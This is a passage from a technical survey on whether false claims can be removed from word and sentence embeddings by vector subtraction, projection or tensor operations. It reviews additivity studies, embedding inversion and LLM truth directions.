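The same holds for "tax", which appears away from "rate" in a share π₂ of its occurrences. If both shares are small, the two words have nearly the same contexts as the phrase, so their average is close to the phrase's vector. The theorem's bound on the error is therefore smaller the more exclusively the two words occur together.

A simplified calculation shows how fast the guarantee weakens. Suppose that the vectors mix in the same proportions as the probabilities, and that the vectors for "tax rate", "rate elsewhere" and "tax elsewhere" all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The error is then

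√[½(π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂)].

With both shares at 0.1, this is about 0.12. With both at 0.9, it is 1.10, which is more than the length of the phrase's own vector. The full proof needs assumptions about how word frequencies are distributed. It also needs the function that converts probabilities into the vector's numbers to be steep near zero and grow slowly for large values, as the logarithm in PMI does.

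The bound is of little use for editing claims because it is weak for phrases that mostly occur apart. "Born in Warsaw" and "won three Nobel Prizes" are such phrases, as are the parts of most sentences that say something new. Addition may still work for them, since a weak upper bound doesn't imply a large error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### How far real phrases depart from the sum

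Paperno and Baroni measured the correction directly. They computed PMI values for adjective–noun phrases that each occurred at least 1,000 times in 2.8 billion words of text, using 872 common nouns as context words. They then examined the 1.8 million positive values for the 4,700 phrases in their test set.

The average was 0.55 for the adjectives, 0.63 for the nouns and 0.80 for the phrases. Additive composition predicts 1.18 for the phrases, the sum of the adjective and noun averages. More than 70% of the individual phrase values were below the sum, as were the averages for over 92% of the phrases. Subtracting the noun average from the phrase average leaves 0.17, less than a third of the adjective average.

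One reason is that adding two word vectors counts a shared topic twice. "Logical", "operator" and "logical operator" are all more common near "calculus" because of their mathematical topic. If the topic makes all three eight times as likely there, each has a PMI of 3 with "calculus", but adding the two words' values gives 6 for the phrase. Another reason is that words in a phrase narrow each other's meaning. "Operator" can mean someone who runs a machine, so it may appear in a text about cars, but "logical operator" hardly ever does.

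Both effects are likely in the Curie sentence. "Nobel" and "Curie" both appear in texts about science and prizes, so the prize claim would probably change the vector of a sentence about Curie less than that of a sentence about a plumber, if the vectors reflect actual usage.

Paperno and Baroni also compared several ways to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its adjective a and noun b. The table shows the mean squared error for models trained on ordinary PMI vectors and on vectors with negative values set to zero.

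| Method | Prediction | Error, PMI | Error, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Addition with a fixed correction | a + b + constant vector | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Multiplication | a × b, number by number | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Weighted addition | αa + βb | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| One matrix for adjectives, one for nouns | Xa + Yb | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| A separate matrix for each adjective | Ab | 0.73 | 0.45 |

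Weighted addition did best, which moderately supports subtraction, provided the editor scales the noun's vector by β before subtracting it. But an error of 0.32 corresponds to a typical miss of almost 0.6 per number, and the average phrase value was only 0.80.

### Removing a meaning with "a NOT b"

The closest precedent for editing a claim out of a vector comes from search engines. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, considers someone who wants to read about spiders and searches for "web NOT internet". An ordinary search engine would find documents about webs and then discard those that contain the word "internet". Widdows instead changes the query's vector before the search. He computes "a NOT b" by orthogonal projection, which removes the component of a along b and leaves a vector at right angles to the unwanted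 word's vector.

*Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) illustrates the method with the word "suit". Its vector mixes two senses because the word occurs in texts about both lawsuits and clothes. Suppose that "suit" is (3, 4) and "lawsuit" is (2, 1). Their dot product is 10, and the dot product of "lawsuit" with itself is 5, so

suit NOT lawsuit = (3, 4) − 2 × (2, 1) = (−1, 2).

Let "attorney" be (3, 1) and "jacket" be (0, 1). The query's cosine similarity to "attorney" falls from 0.82 to −0.14, although the user never mentioned attorneys. Its similarity to "jacket" rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

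This spread to related words is the method's practical advantage. Widdows found that it reduced occurrences of the unwanted term's synonyms and neighbours by up to 76% compared with ordinary Boolean search. In a later experiment described in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro averaged five relevant documents and made the result orthogonal to one irrelevant document. Re-ranking the search results with this vector improved mean average precision, a standard measure of retrieval quality, by up to 10.8%. The vector also included information from the relevant documents, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

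The same spread is a problem for claims. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) describes "rock NOT music" as keeping the parts of "rock" that are unrelated to music, which is what a geologist wants. But an editor who projects "won three Nobel Prizes" out of the Curie sentence doesn't want to lose everything related to Nobel Prizes. The vector for "Curie" probably points partly in that direction, since texts about Curie often mention her prizes. Projection would remove that part of the "Curie" vector along with the claim, whereas subtracting the vectors for the claim's words would leave the "Curie" vector unchanged.

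Despite its name, the operator resembles deletion more than denial. The result is orthogonal to the unwanted word, which makes it irrelevant to that word rather than opposed to it. But the operator removes a topic. "Curie did not win three Nobel Prizes" and "Curie won three Nobel Prizes" have the same topic, so projection would treat the true sentence much like the false one.

An editor might also want to remove several wordings of a claim at once. Widdows's method does this by projecting out the whole subspace that the unwanted vectors span, and it has worked well in search for removing several areas of meaning. But *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* warns that a subspace can grow far too large. With 300 dimensions, 300 slightly different vectors nearly always span the whole space, so projecting out that many paraphrases of one claim could leave nothing of the sentence.

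### OR, and two other kinds of NOT

Naito and colleagues extend the PMI argument from "and" to "or" and "not". If a word means "w₁ or w₂", its probability in any context should be the sum of the probabilities of w₁ and w₂. When PMI values are small, the word's vector is then approximately the average of the vectors for w₁ and w₂, weighted by frequency.

To test this, they created 500 artificial words such as "apple_OR_banana". They replaced both "apple" and "banana" with the new word in a copy of the text, then trained vectors on the original and the copy together. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity with the trained ones of 0.94 for skip-gram and 0.91 for GloVe. The predictions were less accurate for real words such as "electronics", which only approximately means "computer or phone". Across three sets of such words, similarity averaged 0.32 to 0.44, compared with 0.15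 to 0.29 for randomly chosen words.

Naito and colleagues define "not" relative to a category. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents, but "daughter" if the category is parent and child. Within a category, "not w" means any of the other members, so its vector is their weighted average. Measured from the average of the whole category, this vector always points in the opposite direction to w. They observed the predicted pattern in the vectors for numbers. Among the numbers from 1 to 9, 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the average, but on the same side once the category includes negative numbers.

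We can use the formula to distinguish denying a claim from deleting it. Suppose that texts credit scientists with one, two or three prizes equally often, and that the vectors for these claims are 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Denying that Curie won three prizes leaves one or two, so the vector for "not three" is the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Deleting the number while keeping the claim that she won a prize should leave all three possibilities open, so the right vector is that of "one, two or three", which is the category's average, 2. An editor who wants to delete the number should therefore move the vector to the category's average and no further, although in this small example that is also the vector for "two".

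Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, objects to projection at the level of vectors because it makes a word and its negation different kinds of thing. "Dog" is a single direction, but "not dog" is everything at right angles to it. Lewis therefore represents both as matrices. The matrix for "dog" projects onto the direction of "dog", and a broader word such as "mammal" adds up the matrices of dogs, cats, whales and so on. Negation subtracts a word's matrix from the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged:

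not w = I − w.

In a space with one dimension each for dogs, whales and lizards, the matrix for "dog" has the diagonal (1, 0, 0) and the matrix for "mammal" has (1, 1, 0). The diagonal for "not dog" is (0, 1, 1) and for "not mammal" is (0, 0, 1). Every dog is a mammal, so anything that is not a mammal is not a dog, and the matrices correctly preserve this relation. Subtraction also has a clear meaning here. With two of Lewis's three ways of combining a noun with a verb, "non-dogs run" equals "run" minus "dogs run".

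Lewis tested whether the matrices could be used to recognise entailments such as the one from "dogs run" to "mammals move". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method of combining nouns and verbs scored 0.960 without negation. With a negated noun it scored 0.874, which was worse than ignoring the verb (0.921). The test was fairly easy because each wrong answer was a correct entailment with its two sentences swapped, so a model could do well by identifying which noun was broader.

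### Where sums fail for claims

Addition gives the same result in any order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. The true sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw, not Paris" therefore has the same vector as the false sentence "Curie was born in Paris, not Warsaw". No operation on that vector, linear or otherwise, can remove the false claim from the second sentence and leave the first unchanged.

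The exact subtraction at the start of this section has the same flaw, because a sum of word vectors reflects which words occur but not how they relate to each other. "Curie won two prizes and Bohr won one" and "Curie won one prize and Bohr won two" contain the same words except for "prizes" and "prize", which have very similar vectors. Subtracting the vectors for the words in "Curie won two" leaves almost the same vector in both cases, even though only the first sentence makes that claim.

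Tian and colleagues partly account for word order. They label the context words differently depending on whether the target word is first or second in a pair, so "tax" has one vector as a first word and another as a second word. The average for "tax rate" then differs from the average for "rate tax". The method only covers pairs, and to subtract a word, an editor would also have to know its position.

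Adding a vector for "not" doesn't work either. It contributes the same vector to every sentence, whichever claim it negates, so it can't reverse a claim. Negation is also hard to capture in vectors built from usage, because people discuss a claim and its denial in much the same contexts. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues observe in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* that the vectors of predicates and their negations are therefore very similar. *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) proposes vectors with separate parts for a word's domain and its value, so that negation can change the value but keep the domain, and "not red" would still be about colour.

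### Words as matrices

A more thorough approach is to stop representing every word as a vector. In 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, which turn a noun's vector into a phrase's vector. A program can learn the matrix for "red" from the natural vectors of many nouns and of the same nouns with "red" in front. The matrix can then change the vectors for "apple" and "hair" in different ways, although the operation is still linear.

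Also in 2010, Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark extended this idea to whole sentences. In their model, grammar determines how the words combine. A transitive verb is a tensor (a table of numbers with more than two dimensions) that combines with a subject and an object to produce a sentence vector. In Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette's (2011) summary, the meaning of a sentence is a linear function of the tensor product of its words' meanings.

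Word order now matters. For example, if the sentence vector is a single number, the verb is a matrix with a row for each component of the subject vector and a column for each component of the object vector. If "dog" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1), and "bites" has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, then "dog bites man" is 1 and "man bites dog" is 0.

"Not" can also be represented as a matrix that reverses a sentence's truth value. If true sentences have the vector (1, 0) and false ones have (0, 1), the matrix swaps the two numbers, and applying it twice restores the original vector. But these two numbers record only whether the sentence is true or false, so the vector has no separate claims to remove. A larger space would contain more content, but swapping two numbers would no longer be enough to negate a sentence.

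Representing words as matrices and larger tensors takes a lot of memory and training data. In *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?*, Widdows, Howell and Cohen (2021) calculate the size of a relative pronoun, which needs a tensor with four dimensions. If nouns and sentences have 300 numbers each, the pronoun has 300⁴, or 8.1 billion, and takes up more than 30 gigabytes. In Ritter and colleagues' test, the model with a full tensor for each preposition did no better than the plain word vectors laid end to end, possibly because 2.8 billion words of text were too few to train it.

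Subtracting a fixed vector does not generally remove an adjective that is represented as a matrix. Suppose the vector of "red apple" is Ab, where A is the matrix for "red" and b is the vector for "apple". Adding the adjective shifts the noun's vector by Ab − b, which depends on the noun. If "red" doubles the first number and leaves the second alone, it shifts (1, 3) by (1, 0) but (4, 1) by (4, 0). The parallelogram test therefore fails, and the shift measured on one noun is wrong for the other. The matrix itself can't be subtracted from a vector either. Removing the adjective requires applying the inverse matrix, which in this example halves the first number. Some matrices have no inverse. If "red" set the first number to zero, for example, the original noun vector could not be recovered.

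Sentences behave similarly. The model is linear in each word separately, so changing "two" to "three" in "Curie won two prizes" shifts the sentence vector by a definite amount, which an editor can calculate by putting the difference between "three" and "two" through the same tensors. But the shift depends on the subject, the verb and everything else that combines with the number. An editor can therefore compute the right vector to subtract if they know the grammar and all the other words, but not from the finished sentence vector alone.

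## Subtracting a claim from a sentence embedding

Modern sentence encoders are neural networks that process a whole sentence before producing its vector. Nothing in their design makes that vector a sum of parts. Some encoders average the vectors of a sentence's tokens, but each token's vector already depends on the words around it. Researchers therefore have to test whether subtraction removes a claim from such an embedding.

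### The shift that an edit produces

Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, ran an experiment similar to the parallelogram test. They searched two large collections of sentence pairs and found about 4,200 pairs that differ by one simple edit, such as replacing "man" with "woman" or inserting "sad". The pairs covered 60 different edits. They subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, then used a program to cluster the differences without giving it the edit labels. If an edit shifts every sentence by roughly the same vector, its differences should end up in the same cluster.

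The clusters mostly matched the edits. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the seven encoders averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. Adding the two embeddings instead of subtracting them lowered the average to 0.25.

Inserting "sad" adds a claim to a sentence, so this result supports subtraction. But the shifts can form distinct clusters as long as each cluster is narrower than the gaps between clusters. The clustering doesn't test whether a shift that is distinctive enough to identify the edit is also consistent enough to move a new sentence's embedding to the right place.

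Some edits also produced shifts that were hard to tell apart. On a two-dimensional map of the differences for the ELMo encoder, removing "two" from the start of a sentence looked the same as removing "three", and removing "white" looked the same as removing "black". Such a map can merge groups that are distinct in the full space. But if the shifts are nearly equal there too, then "two prizes" and "three prizes" have nearly equal embeddings, because removing the number from either phrase leaves "prizes". Subtraction would then remove the mention of a number, almost regardless of which number it was.

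Barančíková and Bojar point out a further problem with ELMo. They averaged its token vectors to get a sentence embedding, and most of the edits changed a single word, so the difference between two embeddings might be little more than the difference between two word vectors.

*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) describes a control that a test of subtraction could use. In one of the paper's tasks, a classifier receives the embedding of a sentence like "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping" and must decide whether a given verb, "help" or "sleep", is the negated one. An average of plain word vectors cannot contain the answer. If a classifier given such an average still scores above chance, the data must contain some other cue to the answer, and the researchers change the data. Similarly, if subtraction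 works equally well on averaged word vectors, the test has shown only that words can be subtracted.

### Predicting an embedding from its parts

Guo and colleagues went beyond single edits with a leave-one-out test, which adds up attribute vectors to predict a whole embedding. For sentences, they used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" The labels for this request are location, theater name and genre. The full set has 47 labels in 90 combinations. They averaged the embeddings of all the sentences with the same combination of labels, then predicted each average from the others. For comparison, they repeated the test with the labels shuffled among the sentences.

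With SBERT, a small and widely used encoder, the predicted vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.776 with the real one, compared with 0.487 for shuffled labels. The right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. An OpenAI encoder gave almost the same figures. The language model Llama had a higher cosine similarity (0.936), but its shuffled baseline was also higher (0.815).

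These numbers show additive structure, but it is far from exact. At a cosine of 0.776, the part of the actual vector perpendicular to the prediction is √(1 − 0.776²) ≈ 0.63 times as long as the whole vector. High cosines can also be meaningless. In an untrained BERT model, Guo and colleagues' predictions reached a cosine of 0.988, and so did predictions from shuffled labels.

They also ran the test on each layer of SBERT. Layer 0 contains the token vectors before any of the network's six layers has processed them.

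| Layer | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right combination in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |

Guo and colleagues describe an abrupt drop at the last layer and attribute it to that layer specialising in the task the encoder was built for. The drop is smaller than it looks because the shuffled baseline falls even further. If we divide the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, as they do in an appendix, the last layer scores 0.56, compared with 0.66 for layer 5 and 0.49 for layer 0. I would put more weight on the last column.

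By that measure, the finished embedding is no more additive than an average of the token vectors before they influence one another, so much of the result may again come from the individual words.

The test can show only so much about claims because its labels are broader than single claims. "Location" covers Newark and every other city in the data, and averaging over many sentences largely removes the effect of any particular city. The result suggests that mentioning some location affects an embedding in a fairly consistent way, not that "in Newark" does. Guo and colleagues note that the labels can also overlap, since a theater's name may reveal its location.

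### Adding premises to reach a conclusion

Requests don't make claims, but premises and conclusions do. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, wanted a fast way to pick, from many premises, the two that lead to a given conclusion. They say that an encoder has deductive additivity if

cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(c)) > cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(x))

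whenever c follows from the premises p₁ and p₂ and x does not. In words, the sum of the premises' embeddings must be closer in direction to a valid conclusion than to any statement that doesn't follow.

If E(c) equaled E(p₁) + E(p₂), subtracting E(p₂) would leave E(p₁). The definition requires much less, since it ignores vector length and only compares one statement with another. A conclusion also usually contains less information than its premises. "All cats are animals" and "Whiskers is a cat" lead to "Whiskers is an animal", which entails neither of them. If the sum of the premises' embeddings is close to the conclusion's embedding, this is probably because the sentences share words and a topic.

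Sprague and colleagues measured the cosine between a conclusion and three kinds of sum. The averages below are for EntailmentBank, a collection of proofs about school science.

| Encoder | Two random premises | One right, one random | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3, tuned for additivity | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The correct pairs score clearly higher than the random ones. The half-correct pairs score closer to the correct ones, but that alone isn't evidence against additivity. If the premises' vectors were equally long and at right angles, and their sum were exactly the conclusion's vector, a half-correct pair would still have a cosine of 0.5 with the conclusion. But because the scores vary, many half-correct pairs score as high as correct ones, and there are far more half-correct pairs than correct ones.

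When the encoders had to rank the pairs, the mean reciprocal rank of the right pair was 0.54 for GPT-3 and 0.46 for SimCSE. BM25, which only matches words, scored 0.47. A model that read both premises and the conclusion together scored 0.78.

Sprague and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write ten examples of each of 14 types of reasoning, along with misleading premises, to find out which types fail. GPT-3's embeddings did almost perfectly on definitions (0.97) and comparisons (0.96). They did worst on composition (0.62), propositional logic (0.69) and modus tollens (0.70), the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". A sum is poorly suited to modus tollens because both premises mention Q and the conclusion doesn't, so Q would have to cancel out of the sum.

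One failure involves the premises "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday". Out of 16 pairs, GPT-3's embeddings ranked this one tenth for the conclusion "The store is closed". The top pair combined the same conditional with "I need to buy groceries". Adding "It is Sunday" probably moves the sum towards Sundays, while groceries move it towards stores. (The example has the form known as modus ponens, and GPT-3 had a perfect score on the examples with that label. With ten examples per type, the scores may depend a lot on wording.)

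Training for additivity didn't help overall. Sprague and colleagues added three layers to the GPT-3 encoder and trained them to bring the sum of two premises' embeddings close to the embedding of their conclusion. The tuned version did worse than the original on nine types of reasoning and better on three.

### Rebuilding a sentence from its own claims

Li and colleagues tried the most direct test, which compares a sentence's embedding with those of its own claims. They projected the sentence's vector onto the span of the claims' vectors, which gives the weighted sum of those vectors that is closest to the sentence's vector. The residual is the length of the difference between this sum and the sentence's vector. For a sentence vector of length 1, it ranges from 0, if the claims reproduce the vector exactly, to 1, if they contribute nothing.

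The residual was 0.94 for MiniLM, an encoder from 2021, and 0.9999 for the newer Qwen3. Li and colleagues conclude that a sentence embedding is not a linear combination of its claims' embeddings. They contrast this result with the high accuracy of their entailment classifier, which takes the sentence and the claim as text.

These residuals cannot describe the same vectors as the raw cosine similarities in the same study, which were 0.68 to 0.71 between a sentence and a claim. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.7 with one of its claims, that claim alone reduces the residual to √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71, and further claims cannot raise it. A residual of 0.94 would require every claim to have a cosine of no more than about 0.34 with the sentence, and a residual of 0.9999 would require no more than about 0.014. If the residuals were nevertheless correct, subtraction would be hopeless.

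The paper calls the cosines raw but does not state which space the residuals come from. The residuals may come from a whitened space. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then stretches or shrinks the data until they vary equally in every direction. In a pilot study of 48 sentences, Li and colleagues fitted the whitening to the same sentences they were evaluating, and later realised that this had placed each held-out sentence nearly at right angles to the rest.

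In the extreme case, where 48 vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are linearly independent, whitening gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/47, or about −0.02, whatever the sentences mean. Any residual computed from such vectors would be close to 1. This could also explain why Qwen3, whose vectors have more dimensions than MiniLM's, had the larger residual, but that is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms.

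Li and colleagues retracted all the regression results from the pilot. Those results had suggested, for example, that MiniLM's embeddings contain much less information about the number of claims than Qwen3's, but the larger study reversed this. The retraction doesn't cover the residuals. Li and colleagues say they either recomputed the geometric results or labelled them as pilot-scale, and they introduce the residuals as part of the work on 48 sentences.

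So the residuals can't show that raw embeddings are nearly unrelated to their claims, and they don't support additivity either. Suppose a sentence has four claims, and each claim has a cosine of 0.7 with the sentence and with every other claim. The residual is then 0.61, so the claims' vectors still leave out a good deal of the sentence's. The best weight for each claim is 0.23, so subtracting a claim's whole vector would remove more than four times as much as it should.

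Even a low residual would need a control. Claims that didn't belong to the sentence had the same raw cosines of 0.68 to 0.71, so four unrelated claims might rebuild the sentence's vector about as well as its own claims do. A better test would compare the residual left by the sentence's own claims with the residual left by unrelated ones, in the raw space and on many more sentences.

### Embeddings of length one

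Li and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, which is common practice because the dot product of two vectors then equals their cosine similarity. Scaling breaks exact subtraction even if the encoder was perfectly additive beforehand. Suppose that adding the claim p always adds (0, 4, 0) to a sentence's vector:

| Sentence | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
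| A+p | (3, 4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1) |
| B+p | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |

Before scaling, subtracting the shift measured on A from B+p gives exactly B. After scaling, the shift measured on A is (−0.4, 0.8, 0), and subtracting it from B+p gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). This removes the claim but adds 0.4 of sentence A, because adding p and scaling reduced A's component from 1 to 0.6. The result's cosine with the correct vector is only 0.83.

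An editor who knows the direction of p can avoid this by subtracting 0.8 times (0, 1, 0) from B+p and then scaling the result back to length 1. But the right amount to subtract depends on the rest of the sentence. If the rest had a length of 7.5 instead of 3, the scaled vector's component along p would be 0.47, not 0.8. The editor would need the original length to calculate the amount, but scaling discards it.

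The embeddings of two claims also cannot add up to the embedding of both. Two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1 only if their cosine is −0.5, and two claims about the same person will normally be far more similar than that. The parallelogram test is less demanding, because four vectors of length 1 can form a parallelogram. That parallelogram has to be a rectangle, however, so the shift for p must be at right angles to the difference between A and B.

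Length also affects how to interpret a subtraction test by Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*. They had GPT-3.5 fuse neighbouring sentences from news articles. In many of their examples, A is the fused sentence and B and D are the two originals, so removing B from A should leave D. One of their six criteria requires E(A) − E(B) to be more similar to E(D) than to E(B), by some margin.

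With embeddings of length 1, this criterion is easy to meet. The dot product of E(A) − E(B) with E(B) is the cosine of A and B minus 1, so it can never be positive. If A and B have a cosine of 0.7, the difference has a cosine of −0.39 with B. An irrelevant sentence that is equally similar to A and B has a cosine of 0 with the difference, so it would pass in place of D unless the margin were at least 0.39. Bansal and colleagues report that SBERT met their criteria more consistently than encoders based on large language models. Their data would also support a stricter test of whether D is closer to the difference than any other sentence in the collection.

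### Training an encoder to subtract

*Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduces InterSent, a system trained so that operations on its vectors would correspond to operations on sentences, unlike the encoders above, which were built for other purposes. InterSent has an encoder that turns a sentence into one vector, small networks that operate on vectors, and a decoder that turns the result back into text. Its fusion operation combines two sentences, and its difference operation is meant to do the inverse. Given a sentence and a second one whose content the first fully contains, difference should produce the rest.

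Huang and colleagues trained the parts together so that the resulting vector would be close to the embedding of the target sentence and the decoder could produce that sentence from it. They also trained a version that replaced the fusion and difference networks with plain addition and subtraction. The scores are for ROUGE-L, which compares the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the output and the target with the lengths of the two texts. A perfect match scores 100.

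| Operation | Plain arithmetic | Learned nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 62.28 | 64.34 |
| Fusion | 59.02 | 82.19 |

Subtraction comes within about two points of the learned network, its best result in any of these studies, but the second row makes this puzzling. Subtracting a part from the whole to get the rest is the same equation as adding the part and the rest to get the whole, so an encoder that is nearly perfect at one should be nearly perfect at the other.

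The two rows use different data, which may explain some of this. The fusion examples come from rules that join two sentences, often with a word such as "however" that depends on their order, which addition ignores. The difference examples come from Wikipedia edits that split a sentence in two and may rephrase it, so both methods might score in the low sixties because the answer can be worded in many acceptable ways.

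ROUGE-L can also miss the errors that matter most for claims. Suppose that the target is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw":

| Output | ROUGE-L | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Paris | 83 | The claim that should survive became false |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes | 71 | Nothing was removed |
| Warsaw is where Marie Curie was born | 62 | Correct |

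In this example, the only correct output has the lowest score. The second row is especially problematic because a system that returned every sentence unedited might do well on the difference task. Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 62.28 comes from successful removal.

In one example, Huang and colleagues fused "They wanted to do more than just straight news" with "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists", then used the learned networks to remove the first sentence. The decoder produced "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal." This says they wanted to hire comedians, not that they did, and it contains "wanted" and "more", which both appear in the removed sentence. Huang and colleagues present the example as evidence that fusion and removal are inverses, but it supports this only for the general topic, not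 for the claims.

Training the encoder made far more difference than the choice of operation. When Huang and colleagues kept existing encoders fixed and trained only the nonlinear networks and the decoder, the best system scored 47.3 on difference, and SimCSE scored 30.8. Plain subtraction with a trained encoder beat all of these systems. An encoder trained on the same data, but only to place related sentences close together, scored 31.7, so exposure to the right sentences was not enough. Such training does little to make an encoder preserve the details a decoder needs, so the low scores may mean that the vectors lacked those details, not that subtraction failed. In either case, InterSent doesn't help an editor whose vectors come from another encoder.

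### Turning an edited vector back into text

The quickest way to check an edit is to measure the cosine between the edited vector and the embedding of the target sentence. But Li and colleagues' raw cosines suggest that a high value doesn't guarantee that the edited vector encodes the right claims. Comparing two edited vectors with each other is even less reliable. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that subtracting the same vector from the representations of a sentence and its paraphrase made them much more similar, even in layers where neither had a noticeable component along that vector. For example, subtracting (0, 0, 1) from both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5, because both now have a third component of -1.

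Embedding inversion is a more informative check because it turns the vector into text that a person or an entailment classifier can assess. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an inversion method called vec2text. One model guesses a text from the target embedding. A second model then corrects the guess, using the guess itself, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The method repeats this correction step on each new text.

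Using 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from one encoder's embeddings. For an OpenAI encoder, it exactly recovered 61% of passages of about that length, but only 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens. The embeddings of the longer reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the originals, so a reconstruction can contain errors even when its embedding is very close to the original's.

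Those errors could mislead someone who edits a vector and then decodes it to check the result. In a test on clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names, but one reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson". If an edited Curie vector decodes to "won two Nobel Prizes", the decoder may have introduced the number rather than recovered it from the vector.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) later extended inversion to newer encoders, using vec2text with at most five rounds of correction on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Exact recovery reached 47.4% for health-related instructions with a newer OpenAI encoder. With every encoder, reconstructions of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals. But the study did not measure how often names and numbers were preserved, which a check on claims would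 need.

Inversion models learn to reconstruct text from the embeddings of real texts, and subtracting a claim may produce a vector that is not close to the embedding of any text. Morris and colleagues found that adding enough random noise to reduce search performance by only 2% cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. A slightly inaccurate subtraction might do similar damage, and it would then be hard to tell from the garbled text whether the claim was gone.

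In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed a decoder meant to handle altered vectors. They trained a small network to convert the embedding of a clinical trial's abstract into a form that a language model can take in its prompt. A user can ask the model to write out the abstract, summarise it, or list differences between two embeddings. When they moved embeddings along directions for the participants' age or sex, the generated abstracts changed accordingly.

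They scored reconstructions by embedding the generated abstract and measuring its cosine with the original embedding. The best version averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best version of vec2text. A score this high shows that the text is broadly right, but individual claims could still be wrong. A fluent language model may also produce a plausible abstract from a vector that corresponds to nothing in particular, and fill any gap left by an edit.

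An editor can guard against some of these errors by decoding the original vector, the edited vector, and the embedding of the target sentence. If the decoder gets the number of prizes wrong for the original, its output for the edited vector is no evidence about the number. Embedding the decoded text again also helps, because if the result is far from the edited vector, the text describes that vector poorly. But even if the decoded text matches the target perfectly, the false claim may still be detectable in the edited vector. A decoder produces the most likely text, and a weak trace of "three Nobel Prizes" might not change that text, but a probe trained to detect the claim could still find it.

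## Finding the false claim with a truth direction

Subtraction and projection can remove a false claim only if we already know which claim is false. A language model's hidden states might help identify it, since many models have a truth direction, along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate. Researchers have mostly studied this direction using statements that make a single claim. To be useful here, it would have to work on a sentence that makes several claims and indicate which of them is false.

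### Computing the direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with three Llama-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find where a model stores a statement's truth value, they ran it on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the hidden states. They then reran the original prompt, each time replacing one hidden state with its saved counterpart. Three groups of replacements pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". They were at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark took the hidden states in this last group to contain the truth value.

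The simplest truth direction is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights of a linear probe until it classifies the training statements as well as possible. The two methods can disagree, and the disagreement matters for editing.

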